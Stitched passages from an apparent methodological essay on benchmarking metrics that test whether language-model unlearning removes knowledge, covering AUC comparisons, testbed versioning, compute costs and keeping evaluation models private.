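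The drop of 0.16 could mean that the metric overfits the public models or that the private ones are harder. An older hidden-state metric that nobody tuned on either set can help distinguish these explanations. If its AUC goes from 0.88 to 0.84, greater difficulty accounts for about 0.04 of the drop, and the remaining 0.12 suggests overfitting. Five models per group are far too few to be sure, so a reliable test would need dozens.

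The evaluator publishes the testbed in numbered versions and reports that Extraction Strength has an AUC of 0.92 on version 1 and 0.50 on version 2. Averaging the two to 0.71 would hide that the metric detects openly stated knowledge but misses the kind of suppression in version 2.

### What renewal costs

Each new version of the testbed makes older results harder to compare with newer ones. A metric with an AUC of 0.88 on version 2 may be better than one with 0.92 on version 1, but the only way to tell is to run both on the same models. Evaluators therefore have to keep the old models and the code for every metric, including metrics whose inventors no longer work on them.

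The computation is manageable for small models. Dorna and colleagues put the turnaround time for an experiment with their 1-billion-parameter model at 15 minutes, using 20 gigabytes of graphics memory. If a training run takes about that long, the 30 runs needed for a set of pools would take less than a day. But distinguishing an AUC of 0.95 from one of 0.92 with reasonable confidence would require about 150 independent models in each pool, assuming the two metrics' errors have a correlation of 0.5. Using larger models would require far more computation, and so would repeating the robustness tests on hundreds of unlearned models.

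Keeping the models private prevents researchers from tuning metrics on them directly, but it also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes. Deeb and Roger, for example, fixed the duplicate names in their birthday data after a reviewer's question. An evaluator could publish the full recipe at the start and release the private models when the next version replaces them. The evaluator should also limit submissions, because a researcher who can submit 20 versions of a metric and see each score can pick the one that scored best by chance, even without access to the models.

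Artificial models may also be unlike anything real unlearning produces. No standard method confines facts to the first half of a network, so a metric could fail on such models but still work well on real ones. After several rounds, researchers might be designing metrics to detect tricks that only evaluators use. Before adding the new models, the evaluator should check that they reproduce the disagreement that prompted them, with Extraction Strength near zero and the hidden-state metric high. Even then, a real unlearned model could show the same two scores for a different reason.
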